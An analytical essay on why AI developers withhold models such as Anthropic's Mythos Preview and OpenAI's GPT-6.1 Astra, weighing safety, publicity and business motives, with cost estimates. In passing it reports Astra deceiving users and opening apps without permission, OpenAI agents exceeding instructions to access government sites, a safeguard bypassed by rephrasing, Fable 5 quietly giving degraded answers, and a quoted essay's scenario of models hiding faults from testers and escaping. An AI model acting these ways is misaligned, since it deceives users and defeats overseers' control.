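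The new condition may also seldom apply. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead to do safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, a promise to delay while significantly ahead wouldn't provide much time, and it would stop applying when competition was fiercest and a delay was most expensive.

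Still, Anthropic restricted Mythos about six weeks after it removed the commitment. The company appeared to be well ahead in cyber capabilities at the time, so the restriction was consistent with the new wording. The rewritten policy therefore suggests that Anthropic limits how much money it will give up to prevent harm, and that the limit depends on its rivals. It doesn't show that the company had stopped caring about harm.

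OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But it promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its own protections stronger than that developer's.

### What each company would do alone

By the autumn of 2026, leaders of both companies were arguing that the industry should slow down together. Amodei's September essay called for AI companies to "pace" the frontier by improving their most advanced models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He was worried about the Hugging Face attack and about recursive self-improvement, which he believed had begun to speed up progress across the industry that summer.

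Amodei proposed three steps. The first was for companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check how a company trains its models and whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and the evaluators had started work by November. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He noted that some forms of cooperation would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third was for democratic governments to seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

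In his November essay Amodei proposed turning much of this into law, with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules on the overall pace. He said Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. But Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that, apart from embedding evaluators, Anthropic wouldn't pace itself unless the rest of the industry did too. Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing that safe AI was possible, "we would stop". That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic would have to change its mind dramatically before it applied.

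OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar case. He called for an industry slowdown in September, on the same day that OpenAI reported its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). On 22 November he proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they understood their models' behaviour much better and had better tools for monitoring it. Under his proposal, developers would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

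Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it from a model's basic training, before they turn the model into a product. OpenAI published its scores in logarithmic form:

*score = average of −log(probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next)*

A model that always predicted the next piece with certainty would score zero, so lower is better. Stanciuc reported that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If the company used natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece rose from about 37% to 45%. With this seemingly modest improvement, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and new results in mathematics. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

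| Company | What it does or would do alone | What it wants to do with others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gives outside evaluators access; delays a dangerous model while it has a significant lead; would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible | Limits on the rate of progress; coordination with authoritarian governments |
| OpenAI | Has delayed and cancelled its own launches; publishes its perplexity scores | Common capability limits; shared tests and mutual checks |

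The two columns aren't equally good evidence of sacrifice. OpenAI did give something up by publishing the scores, since Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). But Amodei presented a slowdown that binds everyone as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Each company would earn less from new models for a while, but it wouldn't lose customers to a rival that kept going, and the company in the lead might keep its place for longer.

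Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was in the lead and was preparing to sell its shares. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get everyone to agree.

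The proposals may still be sincere. Someone who feared a disaster and believed that one company's pause wouldn't prevent it would ask for a joint slowdown, but so would a company that wanted a rest from an expensive race. Stanciuc noted that Pachocki and Sam Altman had both said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. By that standard, what the companies do on their own is a better test of their concern than these proposals.

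### A real cost and a decisive concern

This view is right about a particular case only if holding the model back had a real cost, at least on the figures executives had, and the company would have been ready to release the model if nobody there had worried about harm to others.

Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million more by releasing a model than by holding it back, after subtracting the expected cost of lawsuits and lost customers. If it holds the model back to protect outsiders, it makes the sacrifice that this view describes. Now suppose the expected cost of lawsuits is higher, and a release would leave the company $10 million worse off. It would then hold the model back even if its executives cared only about profit, so any concern they had for the public wouldn't have changed the decision.

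A financial loss doesn't by itself show that a company made a sacrifice out of concern. A company can lose money on a delay because it misjudged the market or gave in to government pressure. A rival's launch after the decision can also turn a cheap delay into an expensive one, so that the company loses money it never agreed to give up.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a difficult case for this view because OpenAI might have cancelled the launch to protect its sales. Few businesses want an assistant that deceives them and opens apps without permission. Mythos Preview is a more promising case because many customers would have paid for the hacking skill that worried Anthropic.

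## The view that holding back is publicity

Critics suspect that Anthropic gained more from announcing that most customers couldn't have Mythos Preview than it would have earned by selling it to them. When a developer calls its model too dangerous to release, journalists publicize it for free, and officials who would ignore an ordinary product launch ask for a briefing. If the developer adds some filters and releases the model a few weeks later, it loses little income, because most customers have waited. The people in charge may believe their warning. Critics claim only that they would have released the model if they hadn't expected to benefit from the attention.

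Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June 2026, two months after warning the world about Mythos. Writing that month in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the pattern "scare, hype, release" and noted that the company's valuation had leapt between the warning and the sale. He also pointed out that several of Anthropic's founders had helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, and accused them of repeating the same trick for seven years.

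Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared the company to someone who announces a bomb and then sells bomb shelters for $100 million to customers they choose. He accepted that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman is a direct competitor and has issued frightening warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Later in 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking ability.

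*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, was more measured. It said Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt", and that the company had little to lose while Mythos outperformed its top competitors. If no rival sells anything as good, a customer who can't get Mythos has little reason to leave, and Anthropic can go on selling its older models. Once a rival catches up, holding Mythos back costs Anthropic more, because customers can go elsewhere.

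### The reaction to GPT-2

Researchers made the same accusation in 2019. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that most academics in the field had reacted badly to OpenAI's announcement. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special, mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months earlier, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype.

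Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, thought the first complaint missed the point. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed, and people often take a danger seriously only after someone demonstrates it. He couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release the model. He estimated that anyone could train a copy for about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore stop small organisations but not a foreign government that wanted to disrupt an election. It would also give everyone else a couple of months to prepare, as security researchers do when they warn people about a software flaw before publishing the details.

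The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected mainly to how OpenAI handled the announcement. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before publishing its research, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. Outside researchers got a much smaller model and a bullet-point list of risks, so they couldn't check how dangerous the full one was. The EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold it.

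Giving journalists access before academics does look like a publicity campaign, but OpenAI also described the decision as an experiment, meant to make AI researchers think about what they should publish. A developer can want attention for the sake of safety as well as for money, since it's hard to start a public discussion without publicity.

The EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which researchers keep a software flaw secret until the software's owner has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release. This objection is much weaker against Mythos, because software owners can fix flaws in their code, and Project Glasswing gave many of them the model. According to The Batch, Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, which OpenBSD's developers then fixed, but 99% of the serious flaws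 Anthropic reported were still unfixed in April. Anthropic hadn't yet said how many of them had been confirmed.

### Attention, scarcity and reputation

A company can gain from a warning in several ways, and the evidence for some of them is better than for others.

The simplest gain is free attention. Quanta Magazine (2026) suggested that companies use system cards, which they publish voluntarily, to make their products sound scarier than they are because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example was a story in the system card for GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The card left out the prompts and human interventions that had helped produce the model's behaviour, and public speakers then retold the story as a sign of what AI could do.

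Withholding a model can be better advertising than releasing it, because outsiders can't try it and be disappointed. In a column, the law firm Paul, Weiss treated the existence of a model too powerful for public release as "itself a sufficient reason" to stop thinking of AI as hype. An ordinary launch alone probably wouldn't have persuaded the firm of that.

Scarcity may also support a high price. Anthropic charged Mythos Preview users $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) cited estimates that this was about five times the price of Opus. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 when it went on sale, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a later article in The Batch. Reading two million tokens and writing 200,000 would therefore have cost $75 on Mythos Preview,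 $30 on Fable 5 and $15 on Opus 4.8. A customer who had been hearing about Mythos Preview for two months might well think Fable 5's price was reasonable by comparison.

But Anthropic can't have earned much from the high price at first, because it gave Glasswing participants $100 million of free use. Larger models also cost more to run, so a high price isn't evidence that Anthropic was exploiting scarcity.

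A reputation for caution is probably worth more, especially with large companies. A bank can't inspect how Anthropic trains its models, so it may take the company's public restraint as a sign of general carefulness. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the Glasswing approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". If he is right, Anthropic could lose money on Mythos and make it back by selling other models to the same firms.

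Anthropic has promoted itself in this way. In a 2025 statement on its website, Amodei said that run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months while the company deployed AI responsibly. He added that there were products it wouldn't build "even if they would make money". When Anthropic weakened its safety policy in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

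But her criticism raises a problem for the publicity view. If safety sold so well, Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep its promise to pause, or at least to avoid the headlines about abandoning it. Perhaps the company thought it could afford a short hold on one model, but that a promise that might stop it from training models would cost more than the reputation was worth.

### Mythos and Anthropic's fundraising

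Investors are another possible audience. Naureckas (2026), of the media-criticism group FAIR, joked in a headline that if AI companies can destroy the world, they can do a lot for your hedge fund. The article quoted Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who wrote that "wildly overwrought claims", many of them about how destructive AI could be, had driven the industry from the beginning.

The timing looks suspicious because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, raised $65 billion in late May, and on 1 June filed confidentially for its public offering.

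| Date | Event | Valuation | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Before the public knew of Mythos | $183 billion | |
| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview announced | About $380 billion | $30 billion |
| Late May 2026 | Funding round of $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion |
| 1 June 2026 | Confidential filing for a public offering | | |
| 9 June 2026 | General release of Fable 5 | | |

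The May figures come from Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) dates the funding round to the week before the filing. Anthropic's valuation rose about two and a half times between the announcement and the round. To see how much of that Mythos might explain, it helps to split a valuation into two parts:

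*valuation = run-rate revenue × what investors pay per dollar of that revenue*

A valuation of $380 billion was about 12.7 times run-rate revenue in April, and $965 billion was about 20.5 times in May. Revenue growth therefore explains only part of the increase. Investors were also paying about 60% more for each dollar of revenue, which could reflect excitement about Mythos.

But investors had set the $380 billion valuation before the April announcement, and probably before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Nolan reported that run-rate revenue rose 58% in March, which implies it was about $19 billion at the end of February. The old valuation was already 20 times that, so sales growth explains almost the whole increase in valuation. Few customers could buy Mythos during those weeks, so they were buying Anthropic's other models. The publicity may have brought some of them in, but Axios attributed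 Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers, which long predates Mythos.

The timing is weak evidence of motive for other reasons too. Anthropic's valuation had already doubled between December and April, and a company that raises money so often will make most of its big announcements near a funding round. Anthropic also didn't fully control when the public heard about Mythos, because a leak revealed the model in March. And critics could have found almost any schedule suspicious. If Anthropic had released Mythos in April, they could have said it was rushing out a product to impress investors. An email in which executives chose the date to suit the funding round would be much better evidence of motive than the timing.

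Anthropic's prospectus is a more direct test, because it was written for investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's risks included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The founders came closest to using danger as a selling point when they wrote in their letter that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

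Yet Mowshowitz read the same filing and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot", with only brief mentions of existential risk. Such warnings also serve as legal protection, so the number of pages is weak evidence of what Anthropic thought would sell. Anthropic's restraint in the one document every investor was supposed to read is odd if it believed that fear attracted investors.

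### Regulation and political hostility

Frightening the public might also help a company get rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. On its website, Anthropic asks governments to make AI companies publish evaluations of catastrophic risk and summaries of their safety tests. Anthropic already publishes its safety policy, so such a law would change less for it than for a rival that publishes nothing. A dangerous model also strengthens the case against open-weight models, which compete with the models Anthropic sells and can't be withdrawn once released.

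Anthropic's position on open models was publicly disputed in July 2026. Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting such models and Anthropic didn't, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and he described less capable open models as "a public good". He still wanted tighter controls on whatever could make powerful models dangerous, including exports of advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

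He had answered a similar charge in 2025, after David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. He replied, according to 404 Media, that Anthropic hadn't supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, until it exempted all but the biggest developers. That is good evidence that Anthropic didn't want to use this law to crush start-ups. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic didn't want to use it against OpenAI and Google, which the law covers, although both can easily afford to comply.

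Anthropic itself faced the harshest regulation that followed the Mythos announcement, when the Commerce Department's June order led it to switch off Fable 5. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, cited media reports that researchers at Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find them too. Semafor noted that this defence was awkward, because experts who supported Anthropic were now arguing that Fable was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, when for two months Anthropic had been the developer with the exceptionally dangerous model.

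By October Anthropic was warning investors that its views on AI safety could bring political backlash. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the possible consequences named in the filing included investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. The company said it expected to keep speaking out anyway.

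These costs count against the publicity view, but less than they might seem to. Much of the hostility had other causes. In February, before the public knew about Mythos, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company wouldn't let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company can also misjudge the effects of its publicity. And according to Semafor, most of the fights improved Anthropic's reputation for safety among the engineers it wanted to hire.

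Warnings may also put off the wider public. Willison (2026) quoted Amodei's admission in August that people had a negative view of AI. Amodei blamed this mainly on a long-standing distrust of companies and governments rather than on warnings from AI leaders. If he is wrong, the warnings that brought Anthropic attention have damaged the whole industry's reputation.

### Holding back without an audience

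Publicity can't explain why a developer would hold back a model without telling anyone. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 and disclosed this only the following year. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public through a newspaper, and OpenAI then said that the model deceived people and ignored its instructions. That explanation probably doesn't impress customers the way calling a model too powerful to sell may.

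Anthropic hid one of its precautions from users, though a company that wanted credit for every safeguard would have advertised it. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to people who asked for help with building advanced AI. Anthropic had disclosed this only in a 319-page safety document, according to Fortune (2026), and AI researchers were furious when they found it. The company soon changed the system so that users would know when it refused a request or passed it to a weaker model. The Batch suspected a commercial motive other than publicity, since the restriction also hindered people who might build competing models.

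None of this rules out publicity as the reason for restricting Mythos, which Anthropic publicized as much as any model in its history. But even if Anthropic gained from the publicity, that doesn't show it restricted the model for that reason. A food company may win customers' trust by recalling a contaminated product, and may even expect to, but still recall it because it is contaminated.

Withholding Mythos and announcing it were also separate decisions. Anthropic could have withheld the model and said much less about it, although the March leak and the dozens of organisations using the model made complete silence impossible. Instead it published a 244-page system card, its first for a model that wasn't commercially available. A wish for attention could easily explain the size of that announcement, even if Anthropic would have withheld the model anyway.

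## The view that ordinary business reasons explain it

Anthropic might have kept Mythos Preview from most customers even if nobody there had worried about hackers or wanted attention. The model was expensive to run, and the company was already struggling to serve its existing customers. A company that cares only about long-run profit may hold back a model if an early release would overload its computers, help its rivals, or lead to lawsuits, lost customers or trouble with a government. Because an unsafe product is often bad for business, the company can still truthfully call this a safety decision.

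### Too few chips for a large model

Running a model takes chips, and a larger model generally needs more of them for each answer. If a developer has none to spare, it can release a new model only by taking chips from the models customers already use, and the service then slows down or fails.

The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch* reported that Claude had become less reliable in early 2026 because Anthropic's server capacity hadn't kept up with demand. It also quoted an unpublished blog post that Anthropic had accidentally made public. In the post, the company called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The post is good evidence for the business view because Anthropic wasn't yet defending the restricted release against critics.

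In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a filmed interview, Amodei said Anthropic had planned for its computing to grow tenfold in a year. Revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply it by about 80 over a year. He thought a company with enough demand could always get more computing, but that it might take "a month or two". Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview and priced it 60% lower, which is roughly what one would expect if it had been waiting for more chips and a cheaper model.

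*Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that suspicion of a computing shortage had grown by May, partly because outside analysts doubted that Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic maintained that it was restricting access to the model only for safety reasons. About 50 organisations had access, and the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that David Sacks and other US officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint". Both sides could be right, because Anthropic could have enough chips to serve 70 more companies but not everyone who pays for Claude, which would take far more.

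A chip shortage explains why so few customers got Mythos better than it explains which ones did. A company with too little of a valuable product can raise the price until demand matches supply. Anthropic did charge a high price, but it also gave away $100 million of use and looked for participants who could protect important software. When it could serve the general public, it still blocked most help with hacking. A company worried about hackers would make those choices, but one that was only short of chips would have no reason to.

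### Copying by rivals

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it a very large number of questions, recording the answers, and training a smaller model to give similar ones. Researchers call this distillation. It saves the rival much of the cost of developing those abilities itself, but it only works if the rival can use the original model.

Anthropic clearly worries about distillation, since Fable 5 has the filter against copying that TechSpot described. But the filter shows that a company can release a model and still make copying harder.

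Distillation is a weak reason for delay on its own. Suppose rivals need four months after a release to copy a model. The developer gets four months without an equal competitor whether it releases in April or June. Waiting until June delays that income, and a rival may independently build an equally good model in the meantime. The delay makes sense only if the developer benefits from the model while it waits, for example through faster research or sales to a few trusted customers, both of which Anthropic was getting from Mythos.

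A rival that steals a model's weights doesn't need to distil it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training for a new model because it feared such theft. A stolen model could help criminals or a hostile government. But the thief would also get something Anthropic had paid a great deal to make, so a company that didn't care about harm to others might have waited too.

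### Lawsuits and lost customers

If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, or a customer's AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the victims may sue the developer. They might not win, but a company with as much money as Anthropic, whose funds Mowshowitz put at $131 billion, is an attractive target. Insurance may not help much, since Nolan reported that Anthropic had warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

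Anthropic has also publicly admitted things that a claimant could quote. It told investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also said that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, which would make it hard for the company to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen such a use. These statements show that Anthropic takes legal risk seriously, but not that it delayed any particular model to avoid a lawsuit.

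A safety failure can drive customers away long before any lawsuit is decided. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that failures become more damaging as AI agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. He listed loss of trust among business customers, legal liability and tighter regulation among the risks for investors. Amodei also said in the interview that businesses care a lot about trust and long-term relationships.

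OpenAI had good reason to think about trust when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was worse than its predecessor at honesty and asking permission. A business that gave such a model access to its accounts could suffer an expensive mistake and not find out until later.

OpenAI could also manage without the model, since it had just launched three others and expected its next models to be even more capable. Executives who cared only about sales might well have made the same decision.

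But customers also dislike too much caution. In September Axios reported that Anthropic was promoting its new models partly by saying that their safeguards would interrupt people less often. Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Pleasing customers can therefore be a reason to loosen the restrictions on a reliable model as well as to hold back an unreliable one.

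### Pressure from governments

A developer may delay a release to avoid a conflict with a government, which can ban the model, fine the company or stop buying from it. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 three days after launch. The news site AInauten wrote that business customers care about availability almost as much as performance. A voluntary delay of a few weeks may do less damage than withdrawing a product that customers have started to rely on.

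The White House also limited what Anthropic could do with Mythos before June. Officials opposed giving it to more companies, citing both security and computing, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic made the original decision to restrict the model, but by the end of April it wanted to share Mythos more widely than the government did. It seems to have succeeded eventually, since TechSpot reported that about 150 organisations had access by June.

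OpenAI was under pressure in September. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had recently disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models. A week later, it confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing was convenient for OpenAI, but a newspaper broke the story, so the company may not have chosen the date.

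The European Union has more formal powers. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". To offer it in the EU, its developer must notify the authorities, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, 3% of which is about $1 billion.

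Anthropic restricted Mythos four months before the Commission got these powers, and the reasons OpenAI gave for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra were about the model's conduct. A fine of that size could make a company more careful, but the EU's powers will probably matter more for later decisions than they did for these two.

California's SB 53 also applies at release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a catastrophic risk assessment before they release their most powerful models to the public. Such a rule gives a company a reason to delay sales, but little reason to stop using the model internally.

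### The value of internal use

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from about June 2026. That was six weeks before Anthropic announced the model and 15 weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. Amodei said in the interview that Claude was helping the company develop its models, make them more efficient and build products quickly. Nolan reported that by October Anthropic was telling investors that its models wrote "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly did its research.

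A company that withholds a model from customers can therefore keep much of the model's value. For example, a three-month hold might cost a developer $150 million in lost profit. During the hold, its researchers could use the chips that would have served customers and finish the next model two weeks early. If each week gained is worth $50 million, the developer recovers $100 million, and the hold costs it $50 million overall. If the researchers finish four weeks early, the developer recovers $200 million and gains $50 million overall.

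Only the extra research gained by withholding a model counts in this comparison. Staff can keep using a model after it goes on sale, so internal use alone isn't a reason to withhold it. It becomes a reason when chips are scarce, or when a release would help rivals do their own research faster.

Internal use can also go wrong. Anthropic warned investors that a misaligned model could undermine the company's research, create weaknesses in its systems or affect the training of later models.

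### Dangers of a long gap between internal and public models

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that withholding a model from the public can make the world less safe if the company keeps using it. The essay describes AI development as a cycle. A company uses a new model internally for AI research, which helps it build a more capable one. The company releases that model and uses it for the next round of research.

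If a model in this cycle has goals that its developers don't want, it may pass them on to its successors. A safety test just before public release could then come too late, because the model might already be capable enough to hide its faults from the testers or escape from the company. According to the essay, there is a similar danger that a small group of people could use powerful internal models to gain control for themselves.

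A long gap also leaves officials and the public poorly informed. They learn what AI can do largely from models they can use, so they may react too slowly to one that is months ahead. A public release would spread the benefits more widely and give outside safety researchers better tools. The essay says that limited schemes such as Project Glasswing miss most of these advantages. It tentatively advises companies not to delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. For models that can nearly automate AI research, it favors releasing them publicly before using them for that research.

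The essay acknowledges several good arguments for delaying release. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, because criminals have to wait too. Organisations with early access to Mythos reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot, and attackers can no longer use the ones that have been fixed. Public release also lets rivals use a model for their own research or distil it, which could speed up the whole field. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but its guess is that the benefits are greater. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed a low risk of global catastrophe.

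If this argument is right, someone very worried about AI might oppose a hold that affected only customers. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September addressed the essay's concern more directly, because they slowed work on future models as well as sales.

### Why most large models still go on sale

The business reasons apply to some extent to every large model. All of them need chips and might cause an accident, and rivals can try to distil any of them. Yet developers release most of the models they build for sale, so anyone who thinks business reasons explain the Mythos restriction has to say what was different about Mythos.

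One business explanation for holding back the model is that it was unusually large and expensive to run. Another is that it was unusually good at hacking, which made lawsuits and government intervention more likely. But the second explanation depends on the harm the model could do, so the company would be responding to the same danger that worried the public, even if it cared only about the financial cost.

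A company also has little business reason to prevent harms it won't have to pay for. If hackers used Mythos to attack thousands of small firms, most victims would never learn which model the hackers had used, so few could sue Anthropic.

Concern for others and self-interest can also combine. Suppose a company would earn $50 million by releasing a model, but expects to lose $30 million of that to lawsuits and departing customers. Its executives would also give up $30 million to avoid the likely harm to outsiders. Neither consideration alone would stop the release, but together they come to $60 million, so the company holds the model back for reasons of both business and conscience.

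Amodei said in the interview that Anthropic had chosen a business model that mostly fits its values, so it faces fewer hard choices between the two. If he is right, outsiders will seldom see which the company would put first. Tech Trenches was less flattering about this overlap, arguing that Anthropic kept the promises it could afford. Anthropic's case for dropping its promise to pause fits either view, because it would appeal both to a company that wanted to protect its profits and to one that believed pausing alone would achieve nothing.

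### Which cases the view explains

Business reasons explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra well, since the model's faults would have affected paying customers directly and OpenAI had other new models to sell. They also explain much of Google's caution with LaMDA, because Jeff Dean told staff that wrong answers could damage the company's reputation. They explain why Anthropic didn't launch Mythos Preview to everyone in April, but not why it singled out hacking when deciding who could use the model and for what.

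Ordinary business reasons don't explain the delay of the first Claude as easily. Anthropic had a chatbot months before ChatGPT appeared, and it had a strong commercial reason to launch because it was a young company that needed customers and investors. It may have lacked the chips or a polished enough product, but it said it held back because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Business reasons don't explain GPT-2 well either, because OpenAI had no paying customers to lose and wasn't going to sell the model.

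The view is least convincing as an explanation of Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After the California court ruled for the company in August, a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reported. The company told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases or buy nothing. If Anthropic had cared only about avoiding trouble with the government, it would probably have given in.

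## How much money holding back a model costs

Anthropic probably gave up between nothing and about $1 billion in profit by restricting Mythos Preview for nine weeks. The range is wide because the loss depends mainly on whether the company had spare chips, which outsiders don't know for certain. The cost of Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for certain purposes is a little easier to estimate, because executives gave figures in court.

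The monthly comparison between a new model and an old one covers only part of the cost of a hold. Some customers may leave and never come back. On the other side, the company can put the unused chips to work elsewhere, and it avoids any accident the model might have caused:

*net cost of a hold = profit lost during the hold + later profit lost because customers left for good − value of other work done with the freed chips − expected loss from accidents avoided*

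The profit lost during the hold is the monthly figure from the comparison multiplied by the number of months. The value of the freed chips includes their use for research but not sales of the old model, which are already included in the monthly comparison. The expected loss from accidents is the chance of an accident multiplied by what it would cost the company in damages, lost customers and time off the market. Harm to other people counts only if the company ends up paying for it. Caring about those people gives a company a reason to accept the cost of a hold, but doesn't change that cost.

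The total can be negative, in which case the company made money by waiting.

### A worked example: 63 days of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days later. Its run-rate revenue at the announcement was $30 billion a year, or about $5.2 billion over 63 days. If a general release of Mythos Preview would have added 10% to that, holding it back cost Anthropic about $0.5 billion in revenue.

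But the $30 billion figure was soon out of date, since run-rate revenue had reached $47 billion by late May. A better base is Anthropic's actual revenue from April to June, $11,555 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is $127 million a day, or $8.0 billion over 63 days. This estimate may be slightly too high, because sales were growing and the quarter ended three weeks after the hold did.

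| Extra revenue from a general release | Revenue lost, at $30 billion a year | Revenue lost, at the second-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 5% | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 10% | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 20% | $1.0 billion | $1.6 billion |

The estimate also depends on when the hold is taken to begin. Counting from 24 February, as Amodei apparently did when he spoke of a four-month hold, a 10% loss comes to about $1.1 billion. That is a high estimate, because hardly any developer would start selling a model the day its own staff first tried it.

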